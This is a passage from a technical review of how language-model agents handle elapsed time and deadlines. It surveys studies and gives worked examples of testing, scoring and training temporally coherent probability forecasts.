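Training on people's choices worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They required a larger margin between the two when the judges had agreed more strongly. They trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, although the paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart. The test scenarios covered subjects new to the models, but the conversations and time gaps came from the same procedure as in training, so the gains may be smaller in real use.

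TicToc measures agreement with people's habits, which can differ from the checking rule. The judges had no explicit figures for the burden of a check or the harm of a mistake. In a scenario about an intensive care monitor, an agent could reasonably check more often than the judges wanted. The researchers excluded 46% of the versions because the judges were unsure, and explicit figures would help most in those borderline cases.

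The models in that test are now old. In the appointment study, four newer models read the clock in 157 of 168 turns when the prompt omitted the date, but in only 30 of 168 when the date was included. They usually checked the time only when they needed it, although two of them often failed to use it.

### Noticing that a deadline has passed

A simpler skill is telling whether it is too late to act. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, Marín (2025) tested eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on eight such questions. In one, a team must respond to a chemical spill within 20 minutes, and the alert came 25 minutes ago.

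Three models answered every conversational question correctly, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 62.5 percentage points when the prompt was more structured. Marín attributes this to a reliance on familiar wording, but the structured test also applied stricter rules for recognising an answer. Training on 200 artificial examples improved four of five models by 12.5 to 37.5 points and made the fifth 25 points worse.

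The test has only eight questions, so each is worth 12.5 points and the smallest gains amount to one more correct answer. Some of the reported scores also don't fit the described test. Two models reportedly answered "yes" every time and scored 0%, even though half of the correct answers were "yes". This evidence is too weak to support Marín's conclusion that models need a different architecture to learn this skill reliably. Su and colleagues also found that four newer models each answered at least 69 of 70 explicit questions about dates correctly.

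Using a deadline during a task is harder. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The agents had no clock, and each message used up time in proportion to its length. When they knew only the total time, pairs running GPT-5.1-chat reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Including the remaining seconds in each message raised this to 32%. With a limit on turns instead of time, they reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so they could negotiate under a limit they could count.

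A repeated instruction to act urgently worked even better than the countdown, although it contained no information about the time left. Asking the agents to track the time themselves raised the deal rate from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat and from 43% to 56% for GPT-4.1, but slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini. Builders therefore have to test a deadline prompt on the model that will use it.

Time also passes while an agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model reasons. In one task, the agent must message colleagues, then order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

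More recent agents differ widely in how well they manage their time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times. Both agents could read a clock. When *AgentTime* removed the time information from records of finished runs and asked how long the work had taken, the typical error more than doubled for Astra and nearly doubled for Fable.

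## Testing whether an agent's beliefs move correctly with time

An agent may track time accurately, check its facts at sensible moments and still give the treaty a 30% chance in December. To catch such errors, a builder has to test the agent's temporal coherence, meaning whether its beliefs at different times and about different deadlines agree, given what it learned in between.

An evaluator can run two tests in an afternoon, before anyone knows whether the predicted event will happen. The first is to ask the agent, on a single day, how likely the event is by each of several deadlines. The second is to ask the same question several times, changing only the current date given to the agent. Two more tests require forecasts on real questions and, eventually, the outcomes. One examines how the forecasts changed over time, and the other scores them against what happened.

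### Several deadlines on one day

The builder fixes today's date and asks for the probability of a signing by the end of March, June, September and December, using a new conversation for each deadline. A model that can see its earlier answers may simply put the numbers in order. Some prompts can have a similar effect. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* includes one that tells the model to forecast over several periods and suggests that a 40% chance within 12 months might go with 10% within three. (A constant hazard rate would give 12% within three months.) An agent that passes the test with such a prompt may fail without it.

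An agent should not give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, because a treaty signed by September is also signed by December. An agent that answers 20% for a signing by the end of June and 21% for one by the end of December follows this rule, but its answers imply that if June passes without a signing, the chance of one in the second half of the year is 1 − 0.79/0.80, or 1.25%. That would make sense if the only summit were in May. Without such a reason, the agent probably gave similar answers because it paid little attention to the deadline. The builder should therefore convert the answers into the chance of a signing in each interval, assuming none earlier, and look for a reason behind any large change from one interval to the next.

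A further question makes the test stricter: "If they have not signed by 30 June, how likely are they to sign by 31 December?" The three answers must satisfy

P(by December) = P(by June) + (1 − P(by June)) × P(by December, given none by June)

For a constant hazard, this is 0.163 + 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.30.

Checks of this kind for language-model forecasters come mainly from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which builds on a 2023 proposal by Fluri and colleagues. The paper defines ten rules that related forecasts must obey. Under one of them, if event A implies event B, a forecaster can't give A a higher probability than B, so it can't rate an event as more likely by an earlier deadline than by a later one. None of the ten rules is directly about the passage of time.

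Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A check fails if the profit reaches 0.01, about what a forecaster would lose by giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%. This limit is loose for deadlines. An agent that gives an event a 25% chance of happening by September and a 22% chance by December passes easily, and one that says 30% for September fails only if its December answer is about nine points lower.

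The test needs some tolerance because models give varying answers to the same question. If single answers have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, an agent whose average answers are 23.5% for September and 30% for December will give September the higher probability 22% of the time. Averaging 16 answers for each deadline cuts this to about 0.1%, so the builder can set a stricter tolerance. Recent models still make real ordering mistakes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 violated the ordering of nested events.

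All of these answers come from a single day, so they don't test whether the agent's forecasts change correctly with time. An agent could make flawless forecasts in January and still repeat the same 30% in July.

### Changing only the date

To test for that, the builder keeps the question fixed, states in every version that the governments have not signed, and changes only today's date. Each version again needs its own conversation. The answers become easier to compare as average hazard rates over the time left:

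average hazard rate = −ln(1 − p) / time left

In this table, the figure in brackets is the average hazard rate as a multiple of January's:

| Stated date | Agent that always says 30% | Constant hazard | Back-loaded hazard (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 30% (1.0) | 30% (1.0) | 30% (1.0) |
| 1 July | 30% (2.0) | 16.3% (1.0) | 26.8% (1.8) |
| 1 October | 30% (4.0) | 8.5% (1.0) | 18.6% (2.3) |
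| 1 December | 30% (12.0) | 2.9% (1.0) | 7.9% (2.8) |

An agent that still gives 30% with one month left implies a hazard rate 12 times the one its first forecast implied. Few treaties would justify that increase, but some events do. In the debt-ceiling example from *Decay Functions*, the chance of a deal in November should still be close to the original 70%. A test that passes only agents with a constant hazard rate would fail an agent that forecast this correctly.

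It is fairer to grade the agent against its own earlier forecasts for several deadlines. If it said in January that a signing was 10% likely by the end of June and 30% likely by the end of December, it should say 22.2% when told on 1 July that nothing has happened. An agent that says 16.3% has applied the constant-hazard rule and contradicted its own view of the timing. The builder can accept answers within two standard errors of the implied figure, with some extra room for rounding late in the year, because an agent that rounds 2.9% to 5% in December appears to have raised its hazard rate by 73%.

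An agent could pass by lowering every probability as the date advances, so the test needs control questions whose answers should not change. One is whether the governments will go through with a ceremony announced for 31 December. Another is whether they will sign within 12 months of today, if the hazard is constant. A third is the original question without the statement that the treaty is unsigned, which an agent with no source of news should answer with 30% on every date.

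Some controls should be unrelated to time, because a date can affect a model's output for no good reason. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) measures this effect for all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. Other changes can easily be mistaken for an effect of the date. In the paper's pilot with identical prompts, upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses, and processing four prompts at a time instead of one changed 28. The builder therefore has to keep the software and settings the same for every date.

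The position of the date in the prompt also matters. *ViAdminShift* tested 12 models on Vietnam's administrative reform, with today's date in the system prompt and reasoning off. Ten of them gave only the pre-reform answer at least 68% of the time. In a further test of six models, writing "as of" and the date in the question itself lowered that share for every model, by 12 to 76 percentage points. With reasoning on, the same change eliminated such answers. A builder who tries both positions can tell whether an agent overlooks the date or reads it and fails to adjust.

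The stated dates should all fall after the model's training cutoff, since otherwise the model may remember what happened. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) changed the date in a prompt to detect this kind of memory. They gave models a set of economic statistics, told them to use no other knowledge from after a certain year, and asked for a forecast such as next year's interest rate. One version of the prompt gave the date that matched the statistics, and another gave a date long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would have given the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models tested did.

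In that experiment, the right response to a new date was no change. No published study appears to have tested the opposite case by changing only the date on a by-date question and checking whether the probability falls by the right amount. The closest attempts either change something else as well or carry out only part of this test.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduced EvolveCast, which pairs 203 Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items. A model answered each question first given its publication date, then given a later date and a news item. Compared with Metaculus forecasters, the models often revised their answers too little or inconsistently. Because the date and the news changed together, a small revision might mean that the model undervalued the news, ignored the date, or both. Repeating the question with the later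 date but no news would separate these explanations. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show the treaty's probability falling from 30% to 23.5% over three months.

Tao and colleagues included a version of ForecastGym in which the model saw the question and the current time but no search results. They ran it only at the last collection date for each question. Running it at every date, and telling the model that the event has not happened, would turn it into a date-shift test with little extra work.

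### Do real revisions average zero?

Tests with invented dates show how an agent responds to a prompt, which may differ from how it behaves over months of work. To test its behavior over months, the builder records the agent's forecasts on many real questions at regular intervals and adds the outcome, 1 or 0, as the last entry for each question. By the martingale property, the changes in each period should average zero across all the questions, apart from chance.

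Augenblick and Rabin derived a related test that compares the movement in a forecaster's probability to the drop in uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the forecaster updates correctly, movement equals the drop in uncertainty on average. Take the chance that two coin tosses will both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, none of which remains after both tosses.

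If a forecaster's beliefs move more than its uncertainty falls, it tends to change its mind without becoming better informed. If they move less, it becomes confident with too little change along the way. Between 2011 and 2014, over 3,000 people gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and those probabilities moved 20% too much. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid price changes, which looked like trading noise.

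They recommend the test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 30% has an expected movement of 0.21, so a builder needs at least 15 questions like the one about the treaty.

This test misses the main error to expect on a by-date question if it is run only on whole questions. An agent that says 30% until the matter is settled moves by 0.49 if the governments sign and 0.09 if they don't. The average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, the same as the starting uncertainty, so the agent passes. But it moves too much in the first half of the year and too little in the second, by 0.046 each way, and these errors cancel. The builder can expose them by running the test separately for each half. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes splitting the data this way by any variable that an observer knows in advance,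 which would include the time left until a deadline.

The plain average for each period also reveals the error. With a constant hazard, the stuck agent's probability rises by an average of 11.4 points in the first half of the year, then falls by an average of 13.7 points in the second half on the treaties still open in July.

Random error can make a sound agent look erratic. If each forecast has an independent error with variance σ², then n forecasts followed by the outcome add 2nσ² to the apparent excess movement. With 12 monthly forecasts and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the error adds 0.086, or about two fifths of the treaty's expected movement. The builder can correct for this by asking the agent the same question several times on the same day, estimating σ² from the answers and subtracting 2nσ² from the measured excess.

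### Martingale tests on language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. The researchers asked models about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at the beginning and at the end. The score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the initial belief, and it should be zero. In most settings it was positive, so models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had first thought. Higher scores were associated with less accurate answers on questions with known outcomes.

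These changes took place within one piece of reasoning, so the experiment tests consistency in general and involves no passage of time. The score would also detect stale forecasts poorly. Suppose an agent holds five by-date forecasts, from 10% to 90%, each correct in January, and never adjusts them. With constant hazards, the average increase by July is 10 points, but the slope is only about 0.03, because the increase is largest for the middle forecasts and small at both ends. A builder who uses this regression on dated forecasts should check its intercept as well as its slope.

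Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found that noise in the measured beliefs biases both the slope and the excess-movement figure, so that even a perfectly rational agent seems to overreact. They corrected for this and studied five models choosing which experiments to run next. The models still overreacted to new data, most of all after the first batch, whereas He and colleagues found entrenchment. The noise bias cannot explain this difference, because independent noise pushes the slope down and He and colleagues found a positive slope. The tasks also differed, since He and colleagues had models reason about what they already knew, while Akke, Yang and colleagues gave them new results at every step. An agent that follows the treaty in the news both reasons about what it already knows and receives new information.

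A test that checks only the probability of a signing by December may miss an agent that gets that probability right but the timing wrong. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, extend the martingale test to whole distributions. If an agent revises its distribution over signing dates correctly, a date drawn at random from its April distribution behaves like a draw from its January distribution. The share of the January probability that lies before that date is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which standard statistical tests can check. The method applies to forecasts of any kind, including repeated forecasts of a single event as information arrives.

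*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) has language-model agents forecast the same event on a series of dates, which produces the sequences of forecasts that the martingale test needs. The agents either start afresh each time or carry forward a notebook with their current assessment, evidence and open questions. Running the test on both versions would show whether the notebook makes revisions more predictable.

### The questions that drop out

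A builder who tests only questions that are still open will misjudge the agent. Suppose there are 1,000 treaties, each with a 30% chance of being signed by the end of the year and a constant hazard. By July, governments have signed 163 of them, and a correct forecaster has lowered the other 837 to 16.3%. If the builder looks only at those 837, the forecaster appears to have a predictable downward bias of 13.7 points. Including the 163 signed treaties, whose forecasts each rose by 70 points, brings the average change to zero. An agent that left every open forecast at 30% would wrongly appear unbiased if the builder looked only at open questions.

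Looking only at events that happened causes a different error. For treaties that were signed during the year, a correct forecaster's last figure before the signing averages 17%, well below the 30% it started with, so the forecaster seems to have moved steadily away from the truth. The same pattern appears in prediction markets. Nechepurenko points out that a contract's price falls before an event simply because time has passed without the event happening.

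Tao and colleagues stop collecting evidence on a question at its deadline, the start of the event or settlement, whichever comes first, so that the search results never report the event itself. This is sensible for comparing models, but the saved forecasts leave out the final jump to 1 or 0. Anyone who tests them for the martingale property has to add each question's outcome as the last value.

To avoid the trap, the builder should choose questions using only what was known when the forecasts began, and keep them all. If the test has to end before some deadlines, the builder can fix an end date in advance and use the agent's forecast on that date as the last entry for each question still open.

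### Scoring the whole curve

A forecaster who knows very little can still make revisions that average zero, so the builder also needs to grade the probabilities against outcomes. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. To grade a prediction curve, the builder applies the rule on every day until the deadline and adds up the results, counting the error as zero once the event has happened and the agent knows it. The total is also a proper score, so the agent does best by reporting the probability it believes every day.

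For the treaty with a constant hazard, a forecast that follows the correct curve has an expected daily Brier score of 0.111, averaged over the whole year, while one that stays at 30% has an expected score of 0.132. This difference is small compared with the chance variation in a single question's score, so about 40 independent questions of this kind are needed for it to reach two standard errors.

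Averaging each question's score over the days it was open is a mistake because it rewards overestimates. A treaty signed in the second week of January counts as much as one that stays open all year, so the few days before an early signing are weighted very heavily. To get the best score under this rule, an agent would say 65% a week into January, when the correct probability is just under 30%, and 21% in July, when it is 16.3%.

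*Time preference effects in forecasting* analyses the general problem, in which an outcome that arrives early counts for more than one that arrives late. A proper score then stops being proper, and for events that can only happen early, forecasters score best by reporting a probability that is too high. This can happen even when the scoring formula has no fault, because people care more about rewards they will receive soon. Data from a forecasting tournament gave strong evidence that human forecasters respond by overstating the chance of early events. Grading an agent in July on only the treaties that have been settled is an extreme case, because all of them were signed, so the agent scores best by answering 100%.

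If the agent supplies a full distribution over signing dates, the builder can use the continuous ranked probability score, which the same paper studies. For each possible date, the score takes the forecast chance of a signing by then, subtracts 1 if the signing had happened by that date or 0 if it hadn't, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares over all dates. Unlike the time-integrated Brier score, which evaluates forecasts made on many days for one deadline, it evaluates a single day's forecast across many deadlines.

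A score of either kind reflects both the agent's knowledge of treaties and its handling of time. A useful baseline is the agent's January forecast, carried forward by the constant-hazard rule. If the agent's later forecasts score no better than this baseline, its updating has added nothing.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model forecast at five points, from just after a market opened to just before it closed. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (lower is better) was 17% lower than the market's at the first point and 83% higher at the last. All ten models did worse than the market at the last point.

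The models' forecasts may still have improved. A model whose score improved from 0.15 to 0.09 while the market's improved from 0.18 to 0.05 would show nearly the same reversal. Lee and colleagues also ran every model without search, so each answered the same question at five points in time with nothing new to read. If the prompts gave the date, those answers provide most of the data needed for a date-shift test, but the paper reports only their accuracy relative to the market. For all ten models, search improved that accuracy most at the last point. Without search, the models may have missed late news, failed to lower their probabilities as the deadline approached, or both.

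### Coherent agents that are wrong

An agent can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong about the world. It can also pass some tests by giving the same answer every time. The table compares four agents on treaties with a true 30% chance and a constant hazard. All four order the deadlines acceptably, since equal answers count as ordered.

| What the agent says while the treaty is unsigned | Date-shift test | Average change, January to July | Average change after July, treaties still open | Time-integrated Brier score |
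|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, falling correctly | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 17% all year | Fail | +13.6 points | −0.7 points | 0.117 |
| 30% all year | Fail | +11.4 points | −13.7 points | 0.132 |
| 60%, falling at a constant hazard | Pass | −12.9 points | −20.4 points | 0.149 |

The agent that starts at 60% handles time perfectly but has the worst score because it is wrong about treaties, an error that only real outcomes reveal. The agent that always gives 17% takes no account of time, yet its score is nearly as good as the correct agent's. A builder who used the score alone could easily choose it over an agent that judges deadlines better but knows slightly less about treaties.

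FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* examined how consistency relates to accuracy in nine forecasting agents on 1,430 questions. A reviewing model looked for groups of forecasts that did not fit together and changed them, and the company used the average size of the changes to measure inconsistency. The reviewer can also object to forecasts that obey the laws of probability but are implausible together. For example, an agent might give 8% to a Russian invasion of some European country other than Ukraine and 7% to an invasion of Austria, which implies that if Russia did invade such a country, it would very probably be Austria.

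The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The most consistent agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate, and its forecasts needed changes of 0.96 points per question. The least consistent agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, was the least accurate, and its forecasts needed changes of 2.04 points. The changed forecasts scored better against the outcomes than the originals for all nine agents, though only four of the gains were statistically significant.

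The comparison includes only nine agents, and several share a model. The reviewer may also have used its own knowledge to correct plain errors, in which case part of the correlation shows only that accurate agents agree with a good reviewer. The comparison covers consistency in general, with no separate result for the passage of time.

FutureSearch concedes that an agent answering 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent and useless. It argues that among agents whose individual forecasts are reasonable, a coherent but wrong view is hard to produce, because all the errors have to point the same way. A mistaken date, however, easily produces such errors. An agent that believes it is January when it is July will give 30% instead of 16.3% for the treaty and overestimate the probabilities in most other by-date questions, while all its answers agree with one another. The date-shift test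 won't reveal the mistake either, because it supplies the date, so the builder has to ask the agent what day it is.

Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the link varied greatly by rule. For some rules, such as the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while for others it was weak. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until a trader could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

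## Training agents to let beliefs move with time

If an agent fails the date-shift test, its builder can use software to adjust the stored forecasts. But the builder has to train the model itself to adjust forecasts that nobody stored, or to judge whether one summit matters more than the months before it, because software can't do either.

### Rewarding forecasts by their outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but waiting a year for each outcome would be too slow, so researchers use past events instead. *Forecast-Dojo* does this with 1,568 closed Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. The agent receives a question and a past date, searches only articles from that date or earlier, and gives a probability for each possible answer. It then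 gets the same question at later dates, three to ten times per event, without learning the outcome.

The Brier scores below are summed over all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2. A yes/no forecast scores twice what it would on the scale used so far, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

*Forecast-Dojo* first trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to imitate the recorded research of a larger model. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), and it used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. On yes/no questions, the form that by-date questions take, its score improved from 0.704 to 0.539, which is still worse than always answering 50%. Only 40 of the 230 test events were yes/no questions.

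Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used rewards instead of imitation. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events at 3,965 combinations of event and date. The model made 16 attempts at each combination, doing its own searches every time. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed, minus a penalty for malformed answers. Training then favoured the attempts that beat their group's average. The researchers tested the result on later events and on a second set of forecasting questions, FutureX:

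| Version of the model | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook carried between them | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, without a notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Training on several dates clearly helped on Forecast-Dojo, but probably not by teaching the model about deadlines. An agent that ignores the date makes its largest errors near the deadline, so learning to use the date should have helped most there. Instead, the advantage over single-date training was only 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days before an event closed, compared with 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before. The multi-date version also trained on almost four times as many situations, which may explain its advantage.

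The researchers gave different models the same articles to separate the effects of better searching and better judgement. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles. The articles the trained model had found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from being better at turning evidence into probabilities.

### Why these rewards can leave forecasts incoherent

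In theory, rewarding each forecast with a proper score is enough, because the agent scores best on every date by reporting the correct probability, and correct probabilities for different dates agree with one another. Real training falls well short of that ideal, and ignoring time can worsen the score only slightly. In the earlier comparison, the agent that said 17% all year scored 0.117 on the single-answer scale, slightly worse than a correct forecaster's 0.111.

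AlphaBet's training also compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question on the same date, so July's forecast is never compared with January's. The agent is not rewarded when a notebook entry improves a later forecast. Ye and colleagues suggest this is why notebooks did not help. An agent trained this way has no direct incentive to write down a prediction curve or a review date.

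When choosing dates, *Forecast-Dojo* favours days with large price movements or a lot of news, and it drops events whose prices were nearly flat and showed no direction. This uses computing time efficiently but leaves out many of the quiet periods when a forecast should change only because time has passed.

The number of dates per event can also distort the reward. Each event gets roughly the square root of its number of usable days, with a minimum of three dates and a maximum of ten. A question open for 16 usable days gets four dates, while one open for a year gets ten, so each day of the short question counts about nine times as much. Like averaging each question's score over the days it was open, this rewards overestimates. If treaty questions close as soon as the governments sign, a forecast of about 56% a week into January would have the best expected reward, although the correct probability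 is just under 30%. A builder can avoid this by spacing the dates evenly or by weighting each forecast by the number of days it represents.

Training can also make forecasts overconfident. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind AlphaBet, usually divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which probability the training favours. If the attempts differ only slightly, their formula implies that training pulls a yes/no forecast towards the square of its correct odds, so a forecast that should be 30% is pulled towards 15.5%. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened the scores, so AlphaBet leaves it out. A builder who tested only the July forecast, where 16.3% is correct, could mistake an overconfident 15.5% for a sign that the agent understands time.

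### Learning from when events happened

A yes/no outcome omits the date of the event, and a question that is still open has no outcome at all. A model that outputs a survival function can learn from both. *Forecast-Dojo* and AlphaBet don't train this way, but the method is standard in medical statistics. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

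- for an event that happened at time t: −ln f(t), where f(t) is the hazard rate at t multiplied by S(t)
- for a question still open at time c: −ln S(c)

The first term is small if the model assigned a high probability to an event at that time, and the second is small if the model assigned a high probability to the question staying open at least that long.

With a constant hazard rate λ, the terms add up to

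λ × (total time observed) − (number of events) × ln λ

which is smallest when λ equals the number of events divided by the total time observed. Suppose a builder has followed ten treaties. Governments signed three of them, after two, four and six months, and the other seven are still unsigned after four months each. That makes 3 events in 40 question-months, or 0.075 a month, and implies a 59% chance of a signing within a year. With only three events, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.043 a month.

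Dropping the seven open questions would leave 3 events in 12 question-months, or 0.25 a month, which implies a 95% chance of an event within a year. A model trained only on yes/no outcomes does even worse. Every treaty question already resolved in July is a yes, so the model learns to answer 100%, which is also the answer that scores best when only settled treaties are graded. The event-time loss avoids this. Among 1,000 treaties like the running example, governments will have signed about 163 by July, over 5,495 question-months. That is 0.0297 a month, which implies the correct 30% for the whole year.

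Paleka and colleagues propose a stricter remedy for tests on past questions, keeping only those where every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. The rule is safe but excludes every treaty question whose deadline has not passed. With the event-time loss, a builder can train on those questions immediately.

The loss assumes that questions leave the data for reasons unrelated to the event. If a platform withdraws treaty questions when talks collapse, treating them as unobserved makes signings look too likely. *Split the Labor* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each period three possible results: success, failure or neither yet. Suppose a treaty has a 15% chance of being signed in the first half of the year and a 10% chance of collapsing. If neither happens, it has a 20% chance of being signed in the second half. The chance of a signing by December is then 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.20,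 or 30%.

Another method converts event times into ordinary yes/no labels. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) creates one label per deadline and hides those that are not yet known. A treaty signed in August gets "no" for March and June and "yes" for September and December. On 1 July, a treaty that is still unsigned has labels only for March and June, while one signed in May already has a "yes" for December. Every December label known by then is a "yes", so the paper also weights the labels to correct this bias. A builder without suitable weights can instead ask, for each quarter, whether the governments signed a treaty that was still unsigned when the quarter began.

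Language models have learned from event times mainly in medicine. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict which of two patients would have an event first. A patient last seen in year 8 without an event can be compared with one whose event came in year 5, but not with one whose event came in year 10. The model ranked patients 3.1% better than a standard hazard model for deaths in intensive care, and 0.5% better for fractures. A ranking doesn't give the probability of an event by a given date, so a forecasting agent would need a further step to produce one.

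In *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) trained a language model to write out the risk that a hazard model had calculated for each patient. The language model's answers were competitive in ranking and calibration on three medical data sets. This method produces probabilities directly, but the language model also learns the hazard model's mistakes.

A model could also answer with a sample of possible signing dates. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) trains a model to generate event times. The training method cuts off the model's samples where observation ended and compares them with the real data. It did well on artificial data, and the paper also applies it to kidney injuries.

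### Penalising contradictory forecasts

Training can also penalise forecasts that contradict each other. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues used a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 to answer each question in a group of related questions separately. Some questions were opposites, some together covered every possible result, and some were nested, so that one event implied the next. A smaller Qwen model then read each group, along with the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised the probabilities.

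Its training loss had three roughly equal parts. The first was the Brier score, here on the single-answer scale, for questions with known outcomes. The second penalised large departures from the original forecasts, and the third penalised contradictions. For nested events, the contradiction penalty was the amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeded the broader one's. If an agent gave 25% for a signing by September and 22% for one by December, the penalty would be 3 percentage points.

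On 1,587 later questions, the trained reviewer reduced ordering violations by 82.5% and the Brier score by 9.3%. The variants show where these gains came from:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Without the contradiction penalty | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| Reading ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
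| Smallest changes that remove every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The penalty made the forecasts more consistent, but the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasoning behind them. If an event is given a 25% chance of happening by September and a 22% chance by December, the numbers are inconsistent, but they are not enough to determine which is wrong. The reasoning might show that the December forecast did not account for a summit.

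The 82.5% figure covers errors on many kinds of nested events, not just deadlines. The paper's example is a candidate winning by at least 1% or at least 5% of the vote. An agent could also avoid the penalty by giving the same probability for every deadline, and the penalty doesn't compare forecasts made on different days.

A builder could add a penalty for forecasts that are inconsistent over time, using the conditional question from the earlier test. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance of a signing by June, 30% by December, and 30% by December if June passes without a signature. The first and third answers imply a December forecast of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37%, which is 7 points above the 30% the agent gave. Training could penalise the square of that gap. It would still need real outcomes, because an agent that wrongly starts at 60% would incur no penalty if it then lowered its forecast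 correctly as time passed.

### Giving the model a clock

An agent can learn to use elapsed time only if it receives that information. Software usually writes the time into the prompt, where a user's text can contradict it or a long conversation can bury it. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate channel in *ChronoState*. They converted the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers and used these to adjust the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only the added parameters, which made up 0.3% of the total.

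Each task described a situation and offered four actions. The right action depended on the hidden elapsed time. For example, the prompt might include how long a saved file remains valid, and the model had to choose whether to reuse or refresh it.

| Version of the model | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Trained, with elapsed time in the hidden channel | 93.1% |
| Same model, hidden time set to zero | 55.1% |
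| Same model, hidden time taken from another example | 33.2% |
| Trained with the elapsed time written in the prompt | 98.9% |
| Untrained, with the elapsed time written in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Untrained, without the elapsed time | 37.3% |

The model used the hidden time. When that time was wrong and pointed to a different available action, the model chose that action in about 90% of cases. But the written time worked better after training, although it made no difference before training. Builders should therefore start with a written time and train the model to use it. A hidden channel might be useful where untrusted text could alter the prompt, but the agent would still follow a faulty clock.

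The model's training did not carry over well to a new kind of task. In training, questions about when a usage quota resets had appeared only in combination with other conditions, and accuracy dropped to 50.7% when they appeared alone. All the tasks also had definite answers that a few lines of code could compute, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to compare elapsed time with a limit but does not show that it can revise a probability.

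### Training pairs that differ only in the date
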